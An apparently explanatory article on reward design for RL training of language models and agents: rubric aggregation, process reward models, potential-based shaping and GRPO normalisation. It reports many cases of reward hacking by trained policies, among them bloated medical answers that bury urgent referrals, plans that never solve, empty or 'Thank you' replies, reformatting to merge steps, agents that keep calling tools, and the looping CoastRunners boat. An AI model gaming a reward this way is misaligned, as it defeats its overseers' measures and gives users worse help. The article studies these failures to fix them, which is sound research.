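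A sum also doesn't show which criteria an answer met. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* that answers with quite different strengths can receive the same total. They replaced the sum with a statistical model that treats the pattern of met and unmet criteria as evidence of overall quality, and gained 2.8 to 5.6 points on the hardest medical and scientific criteria. Even equally weighted criteria can produce unequal gains if the judge gives graded scores, a problem that *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) examines. If meeting one criterion moves the judge's score from 0.2 to 0.9 and meeting another moves it from 0.5 to 0.7, the first improvement earns three and a half times as much as the second.

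### Multiplying within a group

An alternative is to put related criteria in a group and give credit for the group only if the answer meets all of them. If the criteria are independent, the chance of earning that credit is the product of their probabilities. The table shows how much the expected score rises per unit increase in each probability, as a share of the group's weight:

| Criterion | Chance of being met | Gain under a sum | Gain under a product |
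|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.81 |

Improving C raises the product 4.5 times as much as improving A or B, because C is usually what prevents the group from earning credit. A policy might still work on A if progress on C were more than 4.5 times as hard.

The product gives little training signal when a policy is unlikely to meet any of the criteria in a group. If all three probabilities were 0.2, the gain for each would be only 0.04, compared with 0.33 under the sum. Nearly every answer would score zero for that group of criteria, so GRPO would have few score differences to learn from.

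*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes a method called ProRubric, in which a language model sorts each rubric's criteria into two to five groups and rewrites each group as a short description. Each description ends with a failure clause, a condition that makes the group score zero even if the answer meets everything else in it. For the car accident, the groups cover recognizing an emergency (weight 59), possible causes (118), examinations and tests (36) and clear communication (20). The emergency group scores zero if, for example, the answer presents the situation as non-urgent.

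Failure clauses can cover faults that no criterion mentions, such as recommending a risky test that the patient does not need. Under a sum, an answer can offset a penalty by adding more material, but once a failure clause applies, nothing else in the answer can restore the group's credit.

Passing some groups can still make up for failing others, since ProRubric adds up the weights of the groups an answer passes. An answer that fails the emergency group but passes the other three would score 174/233, or 0.75. One that passes only the emergency group would score 0.25.

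### Editing answers before any training

The researchers tested the incentives by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measuring how the reward changed. This is the same kind of test as cancelling one of Finley's warnings at random. The middle column is for a reward that groups the original criteria without rewriting them or adding failure clauses. All changes are in points out of 100:

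| Edit | Weighted sum | Original criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the general topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

A harmless paraphrase moves each reward by about a point, so smaller changes mean little. When the criteria were summed, an answer could drop its most important recommendation, mention one more item, and score about six points higher. Grouping removed the gain from naming an item, and ProRubric also penalized the needless test.

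Deleting the key advice lowered the score only slightly under all three rewards, including those designed to protect it. One possible reason is that many of the untrained model's answers already failed the group containing that advice. Deleting the advice can't lower the score of a group that already earns nothing, so requiring criteria together protects an essential point only in answers that get the rest of its group right.

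### Higher coverage, worse answers

The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on RubricHub's medical questions and scored it on two sets of criteria from HealthBench. Coverage uses the criteria written for each conversation, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness uses separate criteria that physicians agreed on and played no part in training. These test whether the model makes the right decision for the user, for instance whether it states an emergency referral clearly.

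Training on the weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the model trained this way replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral in a long answer. The ProRubric model's reply was about half as long and met both criteria.

A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, produced both scores. Its agreement with physicians on the appropriateness criteria had an F1 of 0.62, close to the average physician's 0.65. The size of the drop depends on the judge, and it was only 8.2 points when the judge came from the same model family as the training judge. Two judges that compared the answers without a rubric preferred the untrained model in 66% and 94% of the comparisons where they reached a consistent decision.

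To find the cause, the researchers changed one part of the training at a time. Apart from the base model's, these scores are averages over three runs:

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Sum, revised weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
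| Sum, KL coefficient 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| Sum, KL coefficient 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| Original criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Original criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric, no failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric, partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| ProRubric, KL coefficient 0.01 | 48.0 | 30.5 | 4,900 |

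Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost by summing them. Asking the judge to read the whole checklist and give one score from 1 to 10 recovered 10.7 points. Both changes also raised coverage, even though the sum rewards coverage more directly.

Halving the length limit made the answers 42% shorter but hardly improved them. They were still more than twice as long as the base model's, so this control doesn't show what would happen at the base model's length. But the grouped criteria produced much longer answers with higher appropriateness, so length alone cannot explain the difference between the rewards.

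The revised weights tripled the value of critical criteria, removed credit for formatting and duplicates, and penalized needless tests, but they didn't help either. Only 13.5% of the criteria counted as critical, so if the original weights were equal, about 60% of the available credit would still come from the others. A policy could still earn that credit without getting the critical points right.

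A strong KL penalty restored most of the lost appropriateness, but it also kept the model close to where it started. Under the sum, coverage rose only 1.8 points with a coefficient of 0.04. ProRubric with a coefficient of 0.01 gained 3.9 points of coverage and lost 6.1 of appropriateness, which seems to be the best compromise among the rewards in the table. With the coefficient at 0.04, ProRubric's advantage over the sum shrank to 4.3 points, short of the 5-point target the researchers had set in advance.

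In another control, the researchers used no reward and instead trained the model to imitate RubricHub's published answers, each the best of six by rubric score. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, and coverage was about the same as with ProRubric. Using the rubrics only to select answers to copy therefore did no such damage. But imitation made the model worse in other ways, including a 5.7-point fall on a medical exam.

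### What grouping left unsolved

ProRubric still ended 17.3 points below the base model on appropriateness, and its answers were more than three times as long. Grouping had reduced the gain from naming things in passing, but adding relevant, unrequested material still raised the reward. In a matched sample of 35 medical answers, such additions raised the weighted sum by 41.4 points and ProRubric's reward by 48.8.

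Strictness does not seem to explain the improvement. The version with partial credit gave each group a score from 0 to 3 and did about as well as the one that required every criterion. Removing the failure clauses lowered performance by 2.3 points, which is within the variation between training runs. Merging all the criteria into a single group gave the same appropriateness as ProRubric but lower coverage, probably because in about two thirds of the sets of answers that GRPO compared, every answer got the same reward.

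The researchers also compared results across subjects by scoring answers on four general criteria, such as whether the answer addresses the main request first and avoids repetition. Training on the sum lowered this score by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. Grouping the original criteria removed the loss in dialogue in the run they compared, but recovered at most 3.2 points in science, where ProRubric's rewritten groups recovered 7.5.

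Scientific rubrics contain fewer and more demanding criteria, such as deriving a particular energy threshold. Naming an item did not raise the reward under these rubrics, so there was less exploitation for grouping to remove. It is also less clear that training made the scientific answers worse. Without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model's answers almost every time, while another judge, GPT-5.6-luna, preferred the base model's answers in 90% of decided comparisons. The trained model's answers were more complete but less focused, and the two judges apparently weighed those qualities differently.

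### Criteria that depend on other criteria

Grouping treats all criteria in a group alike, but sometimes one criterion makes sense only if another holds. An answer that rules out low potassium as the cause of a patient's symptoms deserves little credit if it has misread a normal potassium level. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents such relations as a graph, linking each prerequisite to the criteria that depend on it. The paper's method, GEAR, reduces the credit for a criterion when its prerequisite is doubtful.

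A language model builds the graph from the question and rubric before training. Each link has a retention factor, the share of the dependent criterion's score that is kept if the prerequisite fails. The factor is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 for an activation link, where the dependent criterion applies only if a condition holds. For instance, a penalty for omitting a medical disclaimer might apply only to answers that give medical advice.

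With one prerequisite, the rule is

adjusted score = d × (q + (1 − q) × λ)

where d is the judge's score for the dependent criterion, q is the score for the prerequisite and λ is the retention factor. All three lie between 0 and 1. A criterion with several prerequisites has its score multiplied by one such bracket for each.

In the potassium example, suppose the judge gives 0.3 for reading the level correctly and 0.9 for the conclusion. If the link is a strong prerequisite, the conclusion's score becomes 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2), or 0.40. The table compares this with other rules, giving the two criteria equal weight:

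| Rule | Score for the conclusion | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Flat sum | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Weak prerequisite, λ = 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| Strong prerequisite, λ = 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Activation, λ = 0 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Hard gate | 0 | 0.15 |

A hard gate treats the prerequisite as either met or failed, and removes all credit for the conclusion if it failed. GEAR's soft gate accounts for the judge's uncertainty, so even an activation link leaves some credit here.

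Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with each rule on medical, writing and legal tasks. The average score was 66.4 with the flat sum, 64.0 with hard gates and 72.6 with soft gates. The ranking was the same with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Randomly rearranging the links lowered the average to 65.6, so the improvement depended on sensible links, not merely on reducing credit.

These rubric scores come from a larger judge, so by themselves they could miss the kind of harm that appropriateness measures. But people also compared 250 pairs of answers without knowing which method had produced each one, and they preferred the soft gate's answer in 73% of the comparisons that weren't ties.

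### Why hard gates lost

Hard gates and strict grouping both withhold credit when something essential is missing, but hard gates did worse than adding up the criteria, while strict grouping did better. How the judge makes its decisions may explain much of the difference.

A hard gate combines separate decisions, each of which may be wrong. Suppose a judge recognizes a met criterion 90% of the time, with independent errors. When an answer meets a criterion and its one prerequisite, the criterion keeps its credit only 81% of the time. With two prerequisites, also met, this falls to 73%. The medical rubrics had about 11 criteria and 11 links each, so a single mistake could remove credit from several criteria. In the grouping experiments, the judge instead read all of a group's criteria and made one decision about whether the answer met all of them, although the researchers' formula describes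 the reward as a product of separate decisions.

Lv and colleagues also measured how much credit remained when the judge marked both a criterion and its prerequisite as met. Hard gates kept 19% of the credit and soft gates 27%. Both figures are surprisingly low, perhaps because some prerequisites had failed prerequisites of their own. In cases that people had labelled, hard gates kept 23% and soft gates 65%.

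Raising every soft gate's retention factor to the fourth power lowered the average score from 72.6 to 68.0, which was still above the hard gate's 64.0. This change made the penalties nearly as severe as a hard gate's, since a factor of 0.6 becomes 0.13 and 0.2 becomes almost nothing. So at least part of the hard gate's lower score probably came from turning uncertain scores into yes-or-no decisions.

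Hard gates may therefore be safer when the decisions are reliable. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a hard gate for questions about images, where a program could check many of the criteria. The reward is zero if an answer fails any essential criterion, or only partly meets two or more, so optional criteria cannot make up for the failure. Across three sets of training data, average scores were 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than with a reward for the final answer alone. The reward also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much the gate contributed.

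### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes another method, which keeps the weighted sum but omits a random 30% to 50% of a rubric's criteria at each training step. It scores all answers to the same question on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them.

On average, dropout leaves each criterion's relative value unchanged, but it makes a lead that rests on a single criterion less dependable. Suppose one answer leads its group by four points on one criterion, and another leads by one point on each of four criteria. If each criterion independently has a 50% chance of being dropped, the first answer loses its whole lead half the time, and the second only one time in sixteen. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition for why the method might work, not as an established explanation.

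They trained Qwen3-8B with a cheap judge and used a stronger one to score its answers on other benchmarks. Dropping about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 50.4 to 57.4 in science and from 28.2 to 30.1 in medicine. The best scores during training changed much less, so dropping criteria mainly slowed the later decline. In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none.

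Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method because one copy can still reward the same behaviour when the other is dropped. With a 50% dropout rate, two copies are both dropped only a quarter of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria as a block, which improved the scores further. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the current answers lowered the medical score to 27.0.

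### Three explanations for one reversal

In several of these experiments, judges using the rubric prefer the trained model, while judges without it prefer the base model. Researchers have attributed this reversal to incomplete criteria, the lack of a precision term, and adding up the criteria scores.

Mahmoud and colleagues favour incomplete criteria as the explanation, since rubrics mostly reward answers for including content. They describe their evidence as correlational and trained each configuration only once. They suggest testing the explanation by changing the weights or adding criteria for what an answer should avoid.

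*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* includes versions of both tests. Revising the weights failed, but adding a criterion helped. The criterion required an answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. Under the weighted sum, it raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as grouping did, without lowering coverage. The researchers left it out of their method because it requires almost the same thing as the physicians' criteria. That overlap makes the result more relevant to the dispute over causes, because it shows that stating a missing requirement can repair part of the damage without grouping.

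The two general criteria that Ryu and colleagues added barely helped, but they made up only about 7% of an average rubric, assuming equal weights. The single criterion added here made up 17% to 33%.

Ryu and colleagues have more than a correlation to support their explanation, because adding a precision term sharply raised the win rate. But the judge's checks on each sentence gave the reward new information as well as a new formula, so the result cannot fully separate the effect of missing precision from that of incomplete criteria.

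The evidence that aggregation matters comes from experiments that kept the criteria's wording fixed. Grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, which an incomplete rubric alone would not explain. The test does not completely isolate the effect of the arithmetic, because grouping also changed the question the judge had to answer. When asked for one overall score, the judge could have marked answers down for faults that were not on the checklist.

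To separate the effects of wording and aggregation, Lv and colleagues wrote each prerequisite into the text of the criteria that depended on it, then used an ordinary sum. This raised the score, averaged over both models, from 66.5 to 70.2, while GEAR reached 73.3 with the original wording. Better wording alone therefore achieved just over half of GEAR's improvement. In medicine, the two kinds of repair worked best together. ProRubric's appropriateness score rose from 36.8 to 43.1 with the added criterion, still below the base model's 54.1.

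## Step-by-step rewards: sum, minimum and difference

A rubric has a fixed number of criteria, and an answer can earn credit for each of them only once. In many other tasks, rewards arrive while the work is still going on. An agent is a policy that acts in steps and observes the result of each, and it may earn something for every target it hits or every correct line of a proof. Training usually tries to raise the sum of these rewards, which researchers call the return:

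return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the first reward, r₂ the second, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and values below 1 make later rewards count for less. The agent has some control over how many terms the sum contains. If it can return to an earlier situation and collect a reward on the way, it can repeat the loop without learning anything new.

Suppose finishing a task takes ten steps and gives a reward of 100, while a ten-step loop gives 15 each time it is completed. With discount factor γ, looping forever is worth 15/(1 − γ¹⁰), counted from the first reward. That is 82 when γ = 0.98, so finishing is better, but 157 when γ = 0.99, so looping is better. When γ = 1, the value of looping has no upper limit, and any loop with a positive total reward eventually beats finishing.

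### A boat and a bicycle

The boat in CoastRunners exploited a loop of this kind by circling a lagoon and hitting the same three targets instead of finishing the race. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the game awards points for hitting targets along the route but not for progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed that a high score would go with winning the race, and had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing. The trained boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored more than a boat can by completing the course normally.

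The boat can keep earning points by looping only because the targets come back. If they stayed down, it could score the lagoon's three targets only once and would have to move on to earn more. OpenAI's suggestions included training the boat to imitate people, since nearly all of them would try to finish the race, and adding a small amount of human feedback. None of its suggestions involved the points themselves.

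The points in CoastRunners were part of the game, but researchers often add such rewards themselves, because a reward that arrives only at the end gives an untrained agent very little to learn from. An extra reward for progress is called a shaping reward. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) used one to teach a simulated bicycle to balance and ride to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. They wrote that this behaviour "was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function" (quoted in Klassen's 2016 lecture on the theory of shaping, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

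Suppose the bicycle earns one point for each metre it moves closer to a goal a kilometre away. Riding straight there earns 1,000 points. Riding in a circle with a radius of 50 metres takes it about 100 metres closer and then the same distance back, which earns about 100 points. Ten circles earn as much as reaching the goal, and the bicycle can keep circling. If it also lost a point for each metre it moved away, each circle would earn nothing.

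### Paying the difference

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this charge for moving away into a general rule. The designer gives every state a number Φ, its potential, which can be any estimate of how promising the state is. A move from one state to the next then earns, on top of the original reward,

shaping reward = γΦ(next state) − Φ(state)

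Along a path through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_n, the discounted payments add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γⁿΦ(s_n) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. With γ = 1, the total is Φ(s_n) − Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the path starts and ends. A loop ends where it began, so its rewards sum to zero regardless of its length or the potentials. With γ below 1, the rewards from a single loop may not sum to zero. But over an endless path, γⁿ shrinks to zero and the total is −Φ(s₀), which no action can change.

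Klassen illustrates the rule with a bicycle on a row of four positions that leads to a goal. Each move costs 1 point, except the last, which earns 100. The table compares two kinds of extra reward, with γ = 1 and potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four positions and 9 for the goal:

| Extra reward | Straight to the goal | One move forward and one back |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | −2 |
| 3 points for each move forward | 106 | +1 |
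| Difference in potential | 106 | −2 |

Both extra rewards encourage the bicycle to go forward, but only the flat bonus also rewards going back and forth. A flat bonus of b points makes that pair of moves worth b − 2, so a bonus below 2 would have been harmless. With the difference in potential, the pair is worth −2 however large the potentials are.

The theorem guarantees that a policy is optimal with the shaping reward if and only if it is optimal without it. The extra reward lowers the value of every policy from a given state by the same amount, Φ(state), so the order of the policies doesn't change, and a nearly optimal policy remains nearly optimal. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other change to the original reward, apart from rescaling it, may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment.

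The proof assumes a Markov decision process, in which the chances of what happens next depend only on the current state and action. With γ = 1, it also assumes that every policy eventually reaches a final state where rewards stop. A time limit can break this assumption. If a run stops after three moves, a bicycle in the fourth position keeps 9 points of shaping reward and one that is back in the first position keeps none, although neither has reached the goal.

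The theorem also can't fix a bad original reward. DeepMind (2020) describes the points in CoastRunners as a shaping reward that was not potential-based, which is accurate if the real goal was to finish the race. But the boat trained on the points alone, so adding a potential-based reward to them would have left circling optimal. The designers would have had to replace the points with a reward for finishing, and then perhaps also reward changes in the remaining distance.

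The guarantee also doesn't cover how fast an agent learns. Some learning methods keep a running estimate of what each action will eventually earn. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that an agent with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as one whose estimates start at values set by the potentials. The potentials therefore work as a first guess, which experience gradually corrects. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) compared potential-based rewards with ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot and found that they sped up learning only marginally but, as the arithmetic would suggest, made the results depend much less on the size of the rewards.

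### Scoring the steps of a solution

When a language model writes a worked solution, each paragraph can be treated as a step. A process reward model is a network that scores each step, usually for correctness, given the question and the steps before it. A correct step earns its full score even if it brings the solution no closer to an answer, so these scores are not differences in potential.

Developers first used process reward models to choose the best of many finished solutions, typically ranking each solution by its lowest step score. The standard training method instead adds the scores. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) argued that this mismatch was the main cause of reward hacking with these models. Suppose the steps of a solution score 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and −0.5, where the last step contains a mistake. Adding two more steps that score 0.8 raises the sum from 1.9 to 3.5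 without fixing the mistake, while the minimum stays at −0.5.

A real solution from their training shows what the sum does to individual steps. The problem was to rotate a complex number around a point. The first three steps discussed how to approach it, and the other six carried out the calculation, with several mistakes. A step's credit is the sum of the rewards from that step onwards, and training makes steps with positive credit more likely:

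| Step | Score | Credit, sum | Credit, approximate minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (approach) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 (approach) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 (approach) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 (calculation) | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 (calculation) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 (calculation) | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 (calculation) | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 (calculation) | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
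| 9 (calculation) | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

Summing the step rewards makes the model more likely to discuss the problem and less likely to attempt it. Taking their approximate minimum makes every step less likely, with the largest reduction at step 5, where the first mistake occurs.

To get these credits without rewriting the training code, Cheng and colleagues transformed the scores before adding them up. For a solution with n steps, the new reward for step i is

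r_i* = r_i × e^(−r_i/T) / (e^(−r₁/T) + … + e^(−r_n/T))

The fraction is a weight that is largest for the step with the lowest score. Lowering the temperature T gives that step more weight. As T approaches zero, the step keeps its whole score and the other steps' rewards approach zero, so the sum of the new rewards approaches the minimum of the old ones.

The table uses T = 1, which only roughly approximates the minimum. In the four-step example, adding two pleasant steps at T = 1 would still raise the total from 0.08 to 0.25. At T = 0.1, the value used in training, the total stays at −0.5. In shorter runs with Qwen2.5-7B, T = 0.1 averaged 45.6 on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 42.8 for both T = 1 and T = 0.01.

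The main experiments trained three models, including Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on about 8,000 mathematics problems. With the sum, that model's training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 its benchmark average was around 30, down from 39.5 before training. With the minimum, training was stable for over 200 steps and the average reached 49.3. Rewarding only correct final answers gave 48.3, but needed about three times as many steps as the minimum to reach the same accuracy on one of the benchmarks.

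The best average score, 53.3, came from using the minimum for all problems and adding a reward for correct final answers on a tenth of them. Most of this combination's lead over either reward alone comes from one benchmark, AMC23, where it scored 82.5 and the others each scored 60.0. On the other four benchmarks, the combination averaged 46.0, the minimum alone 45.4 and final answers alone 45.3. The combination also had the highest average with both other models, though by smaller margins.

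### What the minimum leaves unpaid

The collapse under the sum was what one would expect from the credits in the table. When asked to compute a sum of three trigonometric terms, one model wrote seven steps with headings about which identities to use and how to combine them, but never put in a number. Cheng and colleagues call this "only thinking, not solving".

Scoring a solution by its minimum step score removes the gain from adding good steps, but leaving out bad steps can still raise the score. In the example with scores of 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and −0.5, dropping the last step raises the minimum from −0.5 to 0.8. A solution with only one step, scored 0.8, does equally well. Precision has the same weakness, because a forecaster can get perfect precision by issuing a single warning that is almost certain to be correct.

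In every run that used only the process reward model, the policy eventually exploited this. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it happened at step 270. The process reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell sharply, because the policy had begun to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the process reward model, which processes text from left to right and cannot detect that no solution will follow. That is a measurement fault, but the formula may also contribute, because the minimum has no term for missing steps. "Thank you" contains no mathematical error, so even a perfect check for errors could pass it. The reward for correct final answers adds such a term, and this hacking did not appear when that reward was used on a tenth of the problems.

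The minimum does not penalize repetition, because an extra correct step neither raises nor lowers the score. When the researchers doubled the weight of the process rewards in a run that also used final answers, training suddenly collapsed at step 365. Long, highly repetitive solutions with correct final answers had begun to appear four training steps earlier. These earned full reward for the answer, so the model learned to repeat itself. Withholding this reward from repetitive solutions hardly helped, because the program that detected repetition compared exact text and the model learned to repeat itself in different words.

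### Answers of a single step

One further exploit had nothing to do with how the scores were combined. Like GRPO, the training method used here subtracts a baseline from each reward. In one version, the baseline was the average reward per step in the other answers to the same problem, and the method subtracted it once for every step. If the transformed rewards of an answer with n steps add up to R, and the baseline is b, the first step's credit with γ = 1 is

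credit = R − n × b

Suppose b is 0.1 and two answers both have an R of 0.6. An answer with six steps gets 0.6 − (6 × 0.1) = 0, and an answer with one step gets 0.6 − (1 × 0.1) = 0.5. The minimum rates the two answers equally, but training favours the one with fewer steps whenever b is positive.

The policy learned to write everything as one step. The process reward model counted a new step at each blank line, so the policy only had to stop leaving blank lines, which takes no mathematical skill. In one example, it worked at length through a problem about the median of a triangle without a single blank line and arrived at √545, when the correct answer is 30. The process reward model therefore gave one score to the entire solution instead of scoring each step.

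Cheng and colleagues fixed this by changing the baseline and keeping the minimum. They computed the baseline per token and divided by the maximum allowed answer length, which is the same for every answer. The old baseline depended on the number of steps in each answer, which the policy could change through its formatting. GRPO's usual formula gives a policy similar control because it divides by the length of each response.

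### Agents that kept gathering evidence

Step rewards are most attractive in long tasks, where one final score must cover dozens of good and bad decisions. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers. Each task was to choose shots, order them, trim them, or finish an edit with dialogue, music and transitions. The last of these tasks, Fine Cut, took the untrained model an average of 87 turns, out of a maximum of 100. A judge rated 36% of those turns as harmful and 17% as useful, but a score for the finished edit gives every turn in a run the same credit.

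The researchers therefore added a score for each turn. A language model gave +1 for new information or real progress on the edit, 0 for routine work such as file operations, and −1 for errors. The credit for a turn was

credit = outcome term + λ × step term

The outcome term compares the finished edit with other attempts at the same task. The step term takes the turn's score, subtracts the average score for the same turn number in those attempts, and divides the result by the spread of those scores. Unlike the return, it does not add up scores across turns, so a turn gets no extra credit for the useful turns that follow it.

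An agent can still score higher by looking at another frame than by finishing. Suppose that at turn 40, four of eight attempts inspect new footage and score 1, while the other four save their final file and score 0. With λ = 0.5, the step term adds 0.47 to the credit for inspecting and subtracts 0.47 from the credit for saving. If the two groups go on to produce equally good edits, the outcome term doesn't offset this difference, and the model learns to keep looking. The judge could deduct a point for repetition, but only when the same command gave the same output three turns in a row, so an agent can avoid the deduction by looking at a slightly different frame.

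With λ fixed at 0.5, the step reward continued to rise after update 30 of 50 while the outcome reward fell. By the end, 44% of runs hit a limit on turns or text while the agent was still calling tools to gather evidence. A run that delivers no valid file scores zero. The researchers then tried keeping λ at 0.5 for 20 updates and lowering it along a cubic curve, to 0.06 at update 25 and zero from update 30 on.

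| Training | Score, all tasks | Score, Fine Cut | Turns | Tool calls | Runs cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.152 | 41.7 | 61.4 | 1.5% |
| Outcome only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 45.1 | 52.2 | 0.3% |
| Step rewards, fixed λ | 0.334 | 0.239 | 82.4 | 165.8 | 44.1% |
| Step rewards, λ lowered to zero | 0.447 | 0.293 | 56.9 | 99.5 | 6.2% |

The fixed weight did the most harm on short tasks. In shot selection, the score fell from 0.657 before training to 0.482, about what an agent would get by selecting every available shot. In shot ordering, runs grew to 85 turns, compared with 32 after training on outcomes alone. On Fine Cut, even the fixed weight did better than training on outcomes alone, probably because the model had more to learn about individual turns there.

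Lowering λ gave the best overall score, but nearly all of its advantage over training on outcomes alone came from Fine Cut. On the other three tasks, lowering λ averaged 0.568 and training on outcomes alone averaged 0.559. Zhao and colleagues chose the schedule after seeing when the fixed weight began to do harm, so a different task might need different timing. They also trained each version only once.

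A lower weight limits how long training rewards the exploit, much as stopping early limited the damage from a weak rubric judge, but it does not make the step reward harder to exploit. The model trained this way still made almost twice as many tool calls as the one trained on outcomes alone, even though the step reward was not used in its last 20 updates.

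## Dividing by length and by group spread in GRPO

By default, GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group average by the group's spread, as the film-editing agent's training did with step scores. It then divides the result by the length of the answer. The model learns only from this rescaled number, so both divisions are part of the effective scoring rule.

For each answer in a group, GRPO computes

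advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

credit per token = advantage / number of tokens in the answer

The standard deviation measures how far the group's rewards typically are from their mean. Every token of an answer gets the same credit, so training changes the probability of the whole answer as if the answer's score were its advantage divided by its length.

### Long failures and short successes

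A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 loses 0.01 per token if it has 100 tokens, but only 0.001 if it has 1,000. Adding 900 tokens of filler to the shorter answer therefore cuts the per-token penalty by nine tenths. A right answer with an advantage of +1 gains 0.01 per token at 100 tokens and 0.001 at 1,000, so dividing by length also favours short right answers.

Two methods from 2025 change the divisor. DAPO divides by the total number of tokens in the group, which amounts to using the group's average length for every answer. Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right") uses a constant, such as the maximum length allowed. The table shows the credit per token in a group of four answers, with an average length of 550 tokens and a maximum of 1,000:

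| Answer | GRPO | DAPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 100 tokens | +0.0100 | +0.0018 | +0.0010 |
| Right, 1,000 tokens | +0.0010 | +0.0018 | +0.0010 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −0.0100 | −0.0018 | −0.0010 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.0010 | −0.0018 | −0.0010 |

The table does not show Dr. GRPO's other change, dropping the division by the standard deviation. The constant is the only one of the three divisors that no answer can change.

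Padding a wrong answer with filler is a weak exploit. It raises the effective score without improving the answer, but the score stays below zero however long the answer becomes.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) suspected that the length division was partly why the answers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained with GRPO, grew steadily longer during training. Many researchers had taken this growth as a sign that the model was learning to reason and check its work. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues proposed Dr. GRPO and compared it with GRPO by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems, giving 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Answers became longer under both methods while the reward was rising. After the reward began to level off, answers kept growing under GRPO, while Dr. GRPO restrained this growth. On five benchmarks, Dr. GRPO also made wrong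 answers substantially shorter without a loss of accuracy. Because Dr. GRPO removes both divisions, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the length division.

The researchers found the same length division in five open-source programs for PPO, an older training method whose published formula does not contain it. They suspect programmers carried it over from pretraining, where every block of text has the same length, so the divisor is constant.

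*RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) also blames the equal credit given to every token. When the reward depends only on whether an answer is right, all right answers to a question have the same advantage, and so do all wrong ones. Only length then distinguishes one wrong answer from another, and a useless token in a right answer gets as much credit as a token in the step that solved the problem.

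### When the pressures on length cancel

*Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) explains that training only on right answers favours short answers, while training only on wrong answers favours long ones. GRPO trains on both, and the advantages in a group always add up to zero. In the table, the credits of the two short answers cancel, as do those of the two long answers, so there is no overall pressure on length.

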